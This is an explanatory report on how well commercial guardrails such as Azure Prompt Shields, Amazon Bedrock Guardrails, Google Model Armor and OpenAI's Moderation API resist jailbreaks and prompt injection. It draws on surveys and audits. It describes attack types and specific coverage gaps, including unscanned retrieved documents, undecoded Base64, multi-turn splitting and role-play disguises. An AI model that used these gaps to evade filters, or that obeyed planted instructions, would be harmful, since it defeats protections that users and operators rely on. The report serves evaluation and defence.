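# How well commercial content moderation and prompt-attack classifiers hold up against adversarial text

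## What the classifiers do and what robustness means

Content moderation classifiers and prompt-attack detectors are programs that screen the text going into and out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A content moderation classifier labels text as harmful or not under categories such as hate, violence or self-harm. A prompt-attack detector looks for attempts to manipulate the model, whatever the topic of the text. Cloud providers sell both, and developers can download others and run them themselves. Any such filter is called a guardrail. A guardrail is separate from the model, unlike safety training, which changes the model itself, so a company can add one to a model that somebody else built. A guardrail is robust to the extent that it keeps working when people write text designed to get past it.

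### One request from start to finish

Suppose an airline runs a customer assistant, and a passenger asks whether she can change her flight after check-in. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the steps that follow in its guardrail toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. An input filter examines the question and can allow, alter or reject it. The application then searches the airline's documents for relevant passages, and a second check can remove or rewrite a passage before it enters the prompt. The model writes an answer, which an output filter examines, and the passenger receives the original answer, an edited version or a stock refusal. The toolkit also has checks on the course of the conversation and on any outside tools the model calls, but input and output filters are the most common kinds, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

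The check on retrieved documents exists because LLMs receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody plants an instruction to the assistant in, for example, a web page, and the model may follow it as though the developer had written it. The attack often harms the user, who typed nothing wrong, and a filter that examines only the user's question never receives the planted instruction.

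A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt from the user meant to make the model ignore its safety training or its developer's rules. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the whole system as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the inner filter passes the prompt, the outer filter passes the response, and a separate judge finds the response harmful. Most earlier studies attacked the model without filters, so they may have overstated what an attacker could achieve against a finished product.

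### Two different detection tasks

Harmful content and prompt attacks overlap, but either can occur without the other.

| Text | Harmful content? | Prompt attack? |
|---|---|---|
| "Could you please help me write a note mocking a classmate's weight?" | Yes | No |
| "Pretend you are a pirate and explain the tides." | No | No |
| A line in an online recipe telling any AI assistant to recommend the author's cookbook | No | Yes |
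| The request for the mocking note, plus a claim that the assistant's rules no longer apply | Yes | Yes |

The first request is polite and undisguised. Catching it is the content moderation classifier's job, so a prompt-attack detector that lets it through has made no mistake. The pirate request is neither harmful nor an attack, but a detector may flag it because jailbreaks often use role-play. Researchers call this over-defence. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) similarly distinguishes plainly harmful prompts, jailbreaks and injections, and notes that injections typically mix harmless and malicious passages in one text.

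A product's label isn't reliable evidence of which of the two tasks it performs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on three prompt-attack detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The researchers varied whether an instruction was harmful or harmless in content, and whether it stood alone or inside other text. A detector that recognised injections should score embedded instructions higher than standalone ones, but none of the three did. ProtectAI-v2's average score for harmful instructions fell from 0.226 alone to 0.086 when embedded, and all three detectors gave close to zero to harmless-sounding instructions hidden in a document, which are real indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful content, which is what content moderation classifiers are meant to detect.

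The gap also appears in jailbreak guardrails. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested the LLM-based guardrails in their survey, *SoK*, on 203 prompt injections. The injections did not stop the guardrails from doing their checks, but the guardrails detected only a modest share of them. A robustness figure for jailbreak detection therefore can't be used for prompt-injection detection, or vice versa.

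### Five types of classifier

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails along six dimensions:

- the stage at which the guardrail acts (before, during or after the model's work)
- the technique (rules, trained models or LLMs)
- the unit it examines (single words, a whole text or a conversation)
- whether it only inspects the input or also alters it
- whether it needs access to the protected model's internals
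- whether it can explain its verdicts

Technique matters most for what follows, and it helps to split the survey's three groups into five types.

**Rules** compare the characters of a text with a list of keywords or patterns. The rule stage in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) takes less than a millisecond. Rules are easy to inspect, since anyone can look up which pattern matched. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that rules respond to wording, not meaning, so paraphrases get past them.

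**Encoder classifiers** are small neural networks, often of the BERT family, that process words in context and are fine-tuned on labelled examples to output a label or score. Majhi and colleagues found that one of them, DeBERTa-v3, took 27.5 milliseconds per request on a graphics processor (GPU) and cost $7.68 per million requests. A much older kind of classifier, based on word frequencies, took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and cost under 20 cents per million. The dollar figures combine delays measured on powerful machines with rental prices for smaller ones, so the ratio is more useful than the amounts. Trained classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, but according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* they wrongly flag many legitimate questions about attacks.

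**Classifiers over embeddings** first use a general-purpose model to turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. A simple classifier then works only from those numbers. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the embedding took about 35 milliseconds and the fastest classifier took about 2 more. With another simple classifier, the complete system had a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest one per cent of requests took more than 325.

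**Guard models** are language models fine-tuned to judge prompts or responses against a safety policy. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, can take a prompt and its response together and output a category of harm. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a delay of 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3-8B and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports about 111 milliseconds for the same Llama Guard and roughly four seconds for GuardReasoner. Because the measured delay for the same model differs about fourfold between the two papers, only comparisons within a study mean much. Within each study, written reasoning multiplies the delay by roughly thirty or forty.

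**LLM judges** are general-purpose models that a developer prompts for a safety verdict. They check the text against a policy the developer has written in plain words, which can be changed without retraining the model. Their drawback is delay. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently answer within 100 milliseconds, mostly because of network and serving overhead, while models on local machines had median delays of 81 to 170 milliseconds. Designs that call an LLM for extended reasoning, or have several LLMs debate, take far longer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of systems that control robots, reports 7.6 to 22.8 seconds per task for these designs, compared with 0.12 to 0.60 seconds for fine-tuned guard models.

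### Error rates and the threshold

A classifier's false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful or attacking inputs that it lets through. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Most classifiers output a score, for example between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging an input. That choice sets both rates.

In an invented example, a classifier gives five harmful texts scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20. It gives five harmless texts scores of 0.60, 0.25, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05.

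| Threshold | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 catches one more harmful text without adding a false alarm, which is a reason not to trust a default setting. Catching the last harmful text adds two false alarms. The classifier is the same in every row, and even a filter that flags everything would have a miss rate of zero, so a miss rate is of little use to a buyer without the false positive rate.

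Even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector catches 900 of the attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 harmless prompts, about eleven for every attack it catches. At 0.1%, it flags 999, about one for every attack it catches. For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures how many attacks a detector catches at false positive rates as low as 0.1%.

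### Security, efficiency and utility

Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations of a guardrail should cover its utility, efficiency and security. Utility is the false positive rate on harmless prompts. Efficiency is the delay and GPU memory that the guardrail adds to the bare model. Security requires two measures, and the difference between them matters for every study that reports an attack success rate.

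The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs that get past the safeguard under test, but each study sets its own definition of success. In the survey, an attack succeeds only if it passes the guardrail and an LLM judge then gives the model's response the top harmfulness score. The survey also reports a pass guardrail rate, which counts only whether the guardrail let the attack through and is therefore a false negative rate. The two rates can differ widely because the model may refuse prompts that the guardrail lets through, so a low attack success rate may not be due to the guardrail. Meta's original Prompt Guard, protecting the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, yet only 4.4% of those attacks succeeded. The rate was the same with no guardrail, because the model was refusing on its own. Prompt Guard also let through every attack from X-Teaming,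 an automated multi-turn method, and 91% of those succeeded.

No guardrail in the survey was best on every criterion. GuardReasoner, placed at the input, had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5% against 23.7% for the unprotected model, but it was slow and used the most memory. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged more than 10% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts when it checked only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also checked the response. Checking the response takes longer because the model has to write it first.

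The survey also averages its five measures into a single score. The original Prompt Guard ranks first on this score, even though it let through about 60% of attacks on average, and GuardReasoner applied at the input ranks last. Speed and memory make up two fifths of the score, which might suit a free chatbot on a tight budget but would be a poor way to choose a filter for a crisis line.

### Why accuracy is not robustness

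Vassilev and colleagues equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. An accuracy test counts errors on a sample of texts, so a rare weakness barely affects the result, but an attacker who finds that weakness can use it every time.

A classifier's performance can fall sharply even without an attack. Majhi and colleagues trained a word-frequency classifier on a mixture of nine public collections, and it missed 4.5% of the malicious prompts in held-back texts from the same mixture. When they trained the same kind of classifier on four of the collections and tested it on the other five, it missed 73%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the text a classifier was trained on and the text it is used on. Lowering the threshold for flagging prompts would not easily have fixed the problem, because another word-frequency classifier in the study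 scored 72% of the unfamiliar prompts as confidently harmless rather than borderline.

Some of that fall probably occurred because the classifier had partly learned to detect jailbreaks and was then tested on plainly worded harmful requests. The training collections contain many jailbreaks, while several of the five test collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of plain requests. Even so, a buyer who had looked only at the first test would have expected a miss rate under 5%.

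Distribution shift differs from an attack because nobody wrote those prompts with this classifier in mind. Deliberately altering texts is a harder test, and adaptive evaluation, which revises the texts based on how the classifier labels them, is harder still.

### What a tester can learn from outside and from inside

How severely someone can test a classifier depends on their access to it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can only submit inputs and receive predicted labels, with or without confidence scores. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Customers of a hosted moderation service normally have black-box access.

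With only labels, a tester can measure both error rates on a chosen set of texts and compare products. But if a filter blocks 92 of 100 harmful texts, the labels don't show how close those verdicts were. With scores, the tester can see which verdicts were close and redo the threshold table above. With the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, the tester can also calculate how each part of a text affects the score and use this to search systematically for failures.

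A harmful text that gets through proves that the classifier can miss, whatever access the tester had. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the classifier is robust, and weakest of all after a short black-box test. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Keeping the weights secret doesn't guarantee protection, because attacks built on a model the attacker has sometimes transfer to one the attacker doesn't have. White-box results overstate the risk, because they assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and few attackers on a hosted product do. They are better read as a worst case than as a forecast of the miss rate in ordinary use.

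## What the providers say about their own products

Customers of a hosted moderation service can't inspect the classifier, but they can read what the provider has written about it. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* explains that the company builds content filters and a prompt-attack detector called Prompt Shields into Foundry, its platform for running models, and also offers them separately. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which works with models on its Bedrock platform and elsewhere. Google Cloud's equivalent is Model Armor. OpenAI offers its Moderation API for free.

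All four companies document features and settings at length. None of that documentation gives the share of adversarial texts that the classifier misses.

### What each product detects

The products divide harmful content differently. Microsoft uses four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor has a broad category for dangerous content, and customers can't turn off its filter for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI has 13 categories, some of which are subdivisions of others.

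These differences affect any comparison of miss rates. OpenAI gives a request for shoplifting instructions as an example of its "illicit" category, but that request doesn't clearly fit any of Microsoft's four categories. If Microsoft's filter passes it, that is because the policies differ, not because an attacker has found a weakness.

The providers differ more on prompt attacks. OpenAI's Moderation API has no category for them. Microsoft separates user prompt attacks from document attacks, which are indirect prompt injections. Google combines jailbreaks and prompt injection in one filter. Amazon's filter covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions), but AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines all three as things a user types. AWS uses "prompt injection" to mean a user overriding the developer's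 instructions, so a buyer worried about indirect injection could easily misread the feature list.

The definitions also cover some harmless requests. In AWS's example of prompt injection, a bank customer tells the assistant to forget its instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. Microsoft counts a request to hold the conversation in URL encoding as an attack, and its role-play class includes prompts that attribute human emotions or opinions to the system. So a detection that a researcher records as over-defence may be what the provider intended.

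### Where the filters scan, and where they don't

Microsoft's filters can scan text at four "intervention points": the user's input, the final output, the data an agent proposes to send to a software tool, and the data the tool returns. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The two tool checks were still in preview in June 2026. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a developer sets up violence detection for a model and then gives the agent a guardrail without tool controls, so the tool calls and results are not scanned.

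Amazon's prompt-attack filter relies on the developer to label which text came from the user, because a developer's instruction to act as a polite banking assistant looks much like a user's instruction to act as a chemistry expert. With InvokeModel, one of the standard ways to call a model on Bedrock, AWS filters for prompt attacks only if the developer has put tags around the user's input. The developer can also use tags to leave search results and conversation history out of the check. This avoids false alarms but leaves any indirect injection in the search results unchecked.

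Guardrails also doesn't evaluate the blocks of reasoning that some models write before they answer. Nor does it cover bedrock-mantle, one of the endpoints for reaching Bedrock models, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

Google says Model Armor examines each prompt and response without the conversation history, so it can't connect parts of a request spread over several turns. It also doesn't decode text in Base64, hexadecimal or a cipher. Microsoft lists encoding among the classes of attack that Prompt Shields recognises. The two companies' statements about encoding aren't quite comparable, because noticing a request to talk in code is a different task from reading the coded text.

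OpenAI's API classifies whatever the developer submits. A developer can also request moderation scores along with a model's answer. These scores cover the input, the output, and any tool arguments and results in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. When an application streams an answer to the user as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may have already read it.

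### Verdicts and thresholds

Microsoft grades harmful content by severity (safe, low, medium or high), while Amazon and Google set their thresholds by confidence. For example, an unmistakable but mild insult would score high on confidence and low on severity.

A "High" setting has opposite effects in different products. If each product gave a text its middle grade, Amazon's High setting would block the text, because AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines High as the strictest filter strength. Google's and Microsoft's High thresholds would let it through, because Google's flags only near-certain violations and Microsoft's flags only the most severe content.

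In June 2026, Microsoft described the Low threshold as "least restrictive" and the High threshold as "most restrictive", although Low flags everything from low severity upwards and High flags the least. A cautious customer who followed these descriptions would choose the setting that blocks the fewest harmful texts.

Prompt Shields has no such scale. Microsoft describes its jailbreak models as binary classifiers, and the customer learns only whether the shield detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. A tester therefore can't measure how the error rates would change at another threshold. Amazon now makes that measurement possible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks, which runs jailbreak, injection and leakage detection as separate checks. Each check returns a score between 0 and 1, according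 to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. The API never blocks anything itself, so the customer decides how to act on the score. Developers can call it at any step, including after a tool returns a result.

OpenAI also returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, plus an overall flag. It advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block text automatically, partly because a model's refusal can trigger a flag when it discusses the harmful request. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. The same threshold may give a different miss rate after an upgrade.

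Google recommends Model Armor thresholds that keep false alarms low. It says the most sensitive setting, "Low and above", may suit prompt attacks where a miss would be critical. But for an initial deployment it recommends two less sensitive settings, Medium for prompt attacks and High for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. A test of Model Armor at its most sensitive setting would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs for a customer who followed this advice.

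### Languages, length and defaults

A provider can list a language as "supported" without tuning its models for it. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines a "supported" language as one in which AWS has tested the models but not tuned them, and an "optimized" language as one in which it has done both. AWS lists Bengali, in which the original Prompt Guard caught nothing in Wang and colleagues' survey, as supported but not optimized. It calls its guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages. Microsoft and Google say only that quality may vary outside the languages they have tested.

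Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if it detected a different language from the one the developer had specified, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. It now uses the language the developer specifies.

Length limits have changed even more. In May 2025 every Model Armor filter supported up to 2,000 tokens, which are units of text about four characters long. Google raised the limit for prompt attacks to 10,000 tokens in July 2025 and to 65,536 in August 2026. When a text exceeds the limit and the filter finds nothing, Google Cloud returns a result meaning "skipped" instead of "no match". An application has to handle that result separately, or it will treat unscreened text as safe. Microsoft's standalone service accepts 10,000 characters, about 4% of Google's current limit, and asks customers to split longer texts. AWS's quotas limit throughput. *Amazon Bedrock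 Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) reports a limit of 50 calls per second for AWS's standalone checking service.

The month after each entry below is the date of the documentation or announcement behind it.

| | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Four harm categories; user and document attacks (Jun 2026) | Five harm categories; prompt attacks (Jul 2026) | Five harm categories; prompt injection and jailbreaks in one filter (Oct 2026) | 13 harm categories; no prompt attacks (Nov 2026) |
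| Scans | Input and output; tool calls and results for agents, in preview (Jun 2026) | Input and output (Jul 2026); any text sent to InvokeGuardrailChecks (Aug 2026) | Prompts, responses and text in documents (Oct 2026) | Any text submitted; a model's input and output on request (Nov 2026) |
| Returns | Severity level for harms; yes or no for attacks (Jun 2026) | Confidence level (Aug 2026); score from InvokeGuardrailChecks (Aug 2026) | Match, no match or skipped (Nov 2026) | Flag, and a score per category (Nov 2026) |
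| Customer sets | Severity threshold; block or only annotate (Jun 2026) | Filter strength (Aug 2026); block or only detect (Apr 2026) | Confidence threshold; block or only log (Oct 2026) | Any threshold on the scores, in the customer's own code (Nov 2026) |
| Languages | 8 trained and tested (Jun 2026) | Classic tier 3; Standard tier 84, counting variants in script, of which 17 optimised (Jun 2026) | 9 tested (Jun 2025) | Better accuracy than the previous model in 40 (Jun 2026) |
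| Length | 10,000 characters per text or prompt; up to five documents totalling 10,000 (Dec 2025) | Quotas per second (Feb 2025) | 65,536 tokens for harm and attack filters (Nov 2026) | No text limit in the moderation guide (Nov 2026) |
| Off by default | Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy for the model (Jun 2026) | Standard tier (Jun 2025) | Prompt-attack detection, unless the customer's configuration enables it (Oct 2026) | Scores alongside a model's answer (Nov 2026) |

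As documented, Microsoft's defaults are the most protective of the four. Its filters run on text models by default at the Medium threshold, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the harm categories off. But its descriptions of the defaults for prompt attacks don't quite agree. Its May 2026 list of default protections for text models includes user prompt attacks but not document attacks, while elsewhere Microsoft describes prompt shields in general as on by default. Customers who rely on the document shield would need to check the setting.

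### Amazon's Classic and Standard tiers

Amazon sells two versions of its content and prompt-attack filters. Classic, the older one, handles English, French and Spanish. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, Standard handles many more languages, detects prompt leakage, and finds harmful content inside computer code, for example in comments and variable names. Standard may be slightly slower, and it requires cross-Region inference, so AWS may process a request outside the customer's own data-centre region. AWS left existing guardrails on Classic when it introduced the tiers in June 2025, so those that customers haven't changed since then still use the weaker filter.

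In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), AWS promises that the Standard tier will better detect text with modifications such as typographical errors. In a longer post from the same month, *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS says the tier also protects against named families of attack. These include many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks automatically. AWS gives no separate result for typographical errors or for any of these families.

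The post does give overall figures from AWS's own tests. Compared with Classic, Standard's recall (one minus the miss rate) was 30% better for prompt attacks and more than 15% better for harmful content. Balanced accuracy improved by 16% and more than 7%. AWS calculates that measure as

balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false positive rate).

AWS doesn't say whether "30%" means percentage points or a relative gain. If Classic caught 60 of every 100 attacks, Standard would catch 90 with a gain of 30 percentage points but only 78 with a relative gain of 30%, so it would miss either 10% or 22% of attacks. Read as percentage points, the two prompt-attack figures imply that the false positive rate fell by about two points, which fits AWS's statement that the rate is lower, but a relative reading can fit too. Under either reading, a buyer can't work out the miss rate without Classic's starting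 rate.

The post's most useful figures are the absolute ones, over 78% recall and over 88% balanced accuracy in the 14 most common languages, apparently for harmful content. They imply a false positive rate of roughly 2% (1 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.88), though this is only a rough estimate because AWS gives both figures as lower bounds. At that recall, Standard could miss up to about 22% of the harmful texts in AWS's own test. AWS doesn't describe the test texts or say how many were altered to avoid detection, so this miss rate doesn't measure robustness. It does suggest that the filter misses a substantial share of harmful text before anyone adapts an attack to it.

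### OpenAI's developer document of June 2026

OpenAI published the fullest account of how one of these classifiers was developed, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The document is dated 2 June 2026, but OpenAI ran the evaluations when it released the model, whose name contains a September 2024 date. OpenAI acknowledges that the evaluations don't cover newer datasets or models.

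OpenAI drew the training data from public sources, partners, users and human trainers, and generated some of it itself. It describes a repeated cycle in which it takes real traffic with identifying details removed, uses active learning to choose the examples whose labels would teach the classifier most, has experts label texts, and adds synthetic examples where needed. This should help the classifier with the kinds of text OpenAI's services receive. OpenAI doesn't say in the document whether the training data include deliberately disguised text.

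OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each category. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the curve plots one against the other. The area under it is 1 for a classifier that scores every harmful text above every harmless one. For a classifier that guesses at random, it is roughly the share of harmful texts in the test set.

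| Category | AUPRC, text only |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

AUPRC summarises a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds, so the figure for self-harm instructions doesn't mean that the classifier misses about 33% of them. OpenAI doesn't give the miss rate or the false positive rate at the threshold that triggers the API's flag. The scores also aren't strictly comparable across categories, because a rarer kind of harm tends to produce a lower AUPRC even if the classifier recognises it equally well, and the document doesn't say how common each kind was in the test set.

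OpenAI tested the moderation model on public data, and the outside datasets it names are a poor sample of what users now type into a chatbot, let alone of jailbreaks. They date from 2018 to 2020 and include tweets, Reddit comments and posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, all written for other people years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's current guide shows developers how to combine the moderation model with GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship. The example uses a name that selects the latest version of the classifier. If that is still the September 2024 version, the published evaluation is more than two years older than the model whose answers the classifier now screens.

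The safety evaluations section of OpenAI's document covers only fairness and bias. A classifier may learn to treat the name of a demographic group as a sign of hate, because such names are common in hateful training texts. To counter this, OpenAI wrote template insults and filled in the target with either a real group, to make a hateful example, or a random object such as a blanket, to make a harmless one. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to the training data of an earlier version raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI says the method reduced the bias "to some degree". The document contains no test with misspelled, encoded or otherwise disguised text.

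### What documentation can settle

Documentation is good evidence of what a product does and doesn't cover. It is enough to establish that OpenAI's API isn't a prompt-attack detector and that Model Armor doesn't decode Base64. Admitted limits are especially trustworthy, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. They can also make a test unnecessary. For example, an application whose users hold long conversations needs something besides Model Armor to track those conversations.

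Providers' statements about configuration are a little less reliable, as Microsoft's threshold labels and differing accounts of its defaults show. But a customer can check these statements in an afternoon by looking up the settings and sending a few harmless test messages.

Statements about quality are much weaker evidence. In its release notes, Google announced better prompt-attack detection at least seven times between March 2025 and October 2026 but never gave an error rate. In May 2026 it introduced a new detection model that it says produces "significantly" fewer false positives, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists another update in September. The improvements may well be real, but without figures a customer can't tell whether a new version misses 5% of attacks or 50%, and a test of an old version doesn't show that either.

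Lists of attack types also don't show how often a product detects each type. Microsoft names ten classes of document attack that Prompt Shields recognises, from fraud to malware, but the list would be accurate even if Prompt Shields caught only 1% of the attacks in each class.

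## Audits of deployed services

Outsiders can measure the error rates that providers leave out of their documentation by sending texts with known correct labels to a service and counting the mistakes. Two audits did this with products then on sale. One tested whole platforms against jailbreaks, and the other tested five moderation services on hate speech.

### Three platforms and 123 known jailbreaks

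*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The researchers tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms, which they call Platforms 1, 2 and 3, and finished before 10 March 2025. They ran the same language model on all three and turned on every content and prompt-attack filter at its strictest setting.

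The 123 jailbreaks came from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. The researchers started with 300 and kept those that human evaluators had already judged successful. The 1,000 harmless prompts were mostly general-knowledge questions, maths problems, Python code and descriptions of photographs. A few contained alarming words in harmless contexts, as in a question about the history of the War on Drugs.

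| Input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |

Platform 1's filter was clearly the weakest against these jailbreaks, but the results don't show whether Platform 2 or Platform 3 was better. With only 123 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates overlap, at about 85% to 95% for Platform 2 and about 87% to 96% for Platform 3.

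Because both platforms received the same prompts, they can be compared more sharply on only the prompts where they disagreed. Platform 2 missed 11 prompts and Platform 3 missed 9. If Platform 2 missed all 9 of those as well, the platforms disagreed on just two prompts, both in Platform 3's favour, and two coin flips land the same way half the time. If they shared only five misses, the disagreements split six to four in Platform 3's favour, which is no stronger evidence of a real difference.

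The difference in false alarms, 6 against 131, is far too large to be chance. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. A maths tutoring service could expect a rate well above 13.1%, while a travel agent might see a much lower one. Not every provider recommends the strictest settings, so a typical customer may get fewer false alarms and more misses. Benchmarks of harmless prompts that resemble attacks are a harder test of over-blocking than this set, in which most prompts looked nothing like an attack.

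Most of the jailbreaks that got through used role-play: 42 of the 51 that the researchers classified for Platform 1, 10 of 11 for Platform 2 and 7 of 9 for Platform 3. (The Platform 1 figures are inconsistent, since blocking 65 of 123 prompts leaves 58, not 51.) Palo Alto Networks concludes that role-play is an effective disguise, which may be right, but the study doesn't report how many of the 123 prompts used it. If nearly all of them did, nearly all the misses would too, even if role-play made no difference.

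### Why the output filters caught so little

The output filters caught only 2, 1 and 0 harmful responses, or at most 1.6% of the 123 jailbreaks. These rates understate the share of harmful responses that the filters catch, because the model usually refused and left them nothing harmful to block.

Another, fairer breakdown in the study shows that with the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 answers for the output filters to catch.

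| Output filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 14 answers | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Missed | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The study doesn't explain why the two sets of counts differ. The smaller counts probably include only jailbreaks that had already passed the input filter. By the larger counts, the filters caught between 57% and 93% of the harmful answers, but 14 answers are too few to rank the filters reliably.

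The model's refusals also protected users when the input filters failed. Platform 1's input filter missed at least 51 jailbreaks, but the user received harmful content in only five of those cases. On the other two platforms, none of the missed jailbreaks produced a harmful answer. A customer who used the same filters with a model that had weaker safety training could not count on such good results.

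It is generally hard to separate a guardrail's contribution from the model's. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that the guardrail's share of a system's refusals depends on what the test protocol passes to it. A buyer comparing guardrails therefore needs to know how many harmful answers each output filter had a chance to catch, as well as how many it caught.

### The cost of false alarms in ordinary traffic

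Jailbreaks made up 11% of the prompts in this test, probably far more than in most real services. In a service like the one imagined earlier, where 0.1% of a million requests are attacks, the input filters would produce these results if they kept their error rates from the test:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 528 | 911 | 927 |
| Attacks missed | 472 | 89 | 73 |
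| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 130,900 |
| Harmless requests blocked per attack blocked | 2 | 7 | 141 |

Moving from Platform 2 to Platform 3 would stop 16 more attacks but block about 124,900 more harmless requests, or more than 7,000 for each extra attack stopped. Even the 16 may not be real, because they come from the two-prompt difference, which could easily be due to chance. Platform 3's settings would make sense only where a missed attack was extremely damaging, or where a block only triggered a second check.

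The estimate of 6,000 blocked requests for Platform 2 is also uncertain. Six false positives in 1,000 harmless prompts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.3%, or roughly 3,000 to 13,000 blocked requests. A buyer who needs to measure a false positive rate this low should test many more than 1,000 harmless prompts, preferably from the service's own traffic.

### Five moderation services and hate speech

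In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited content moderation classifiers but not jailbreak defences. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API, and Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

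They used four English datasets. Civil Comments (longer comments) and HateXplain (short posts) contain mostly explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which may rely on stereotypes, sarcasm or coded language and often contains no slur. People wrote the texts in SBIC, while a language model generated those in ToxiGen. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate.

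| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8%, 8% | 20%, 44% | 25%, 13% | 52%, 7% |
| Google | 2%, 58% | 4%, 77% | 22%, 50% | 36%, 39% |
| Microsoft | 28%, 20% | 10%, 61% | 42%, 32% | 64%, 16% |
| OpenAI | 26%, 17% | 9%, 41% | 53%, 9% | 33% or 54%, 6% |
| Perspective | 21%, 3% | 21%, 42% | 55%, 22% | 75%, 1% |

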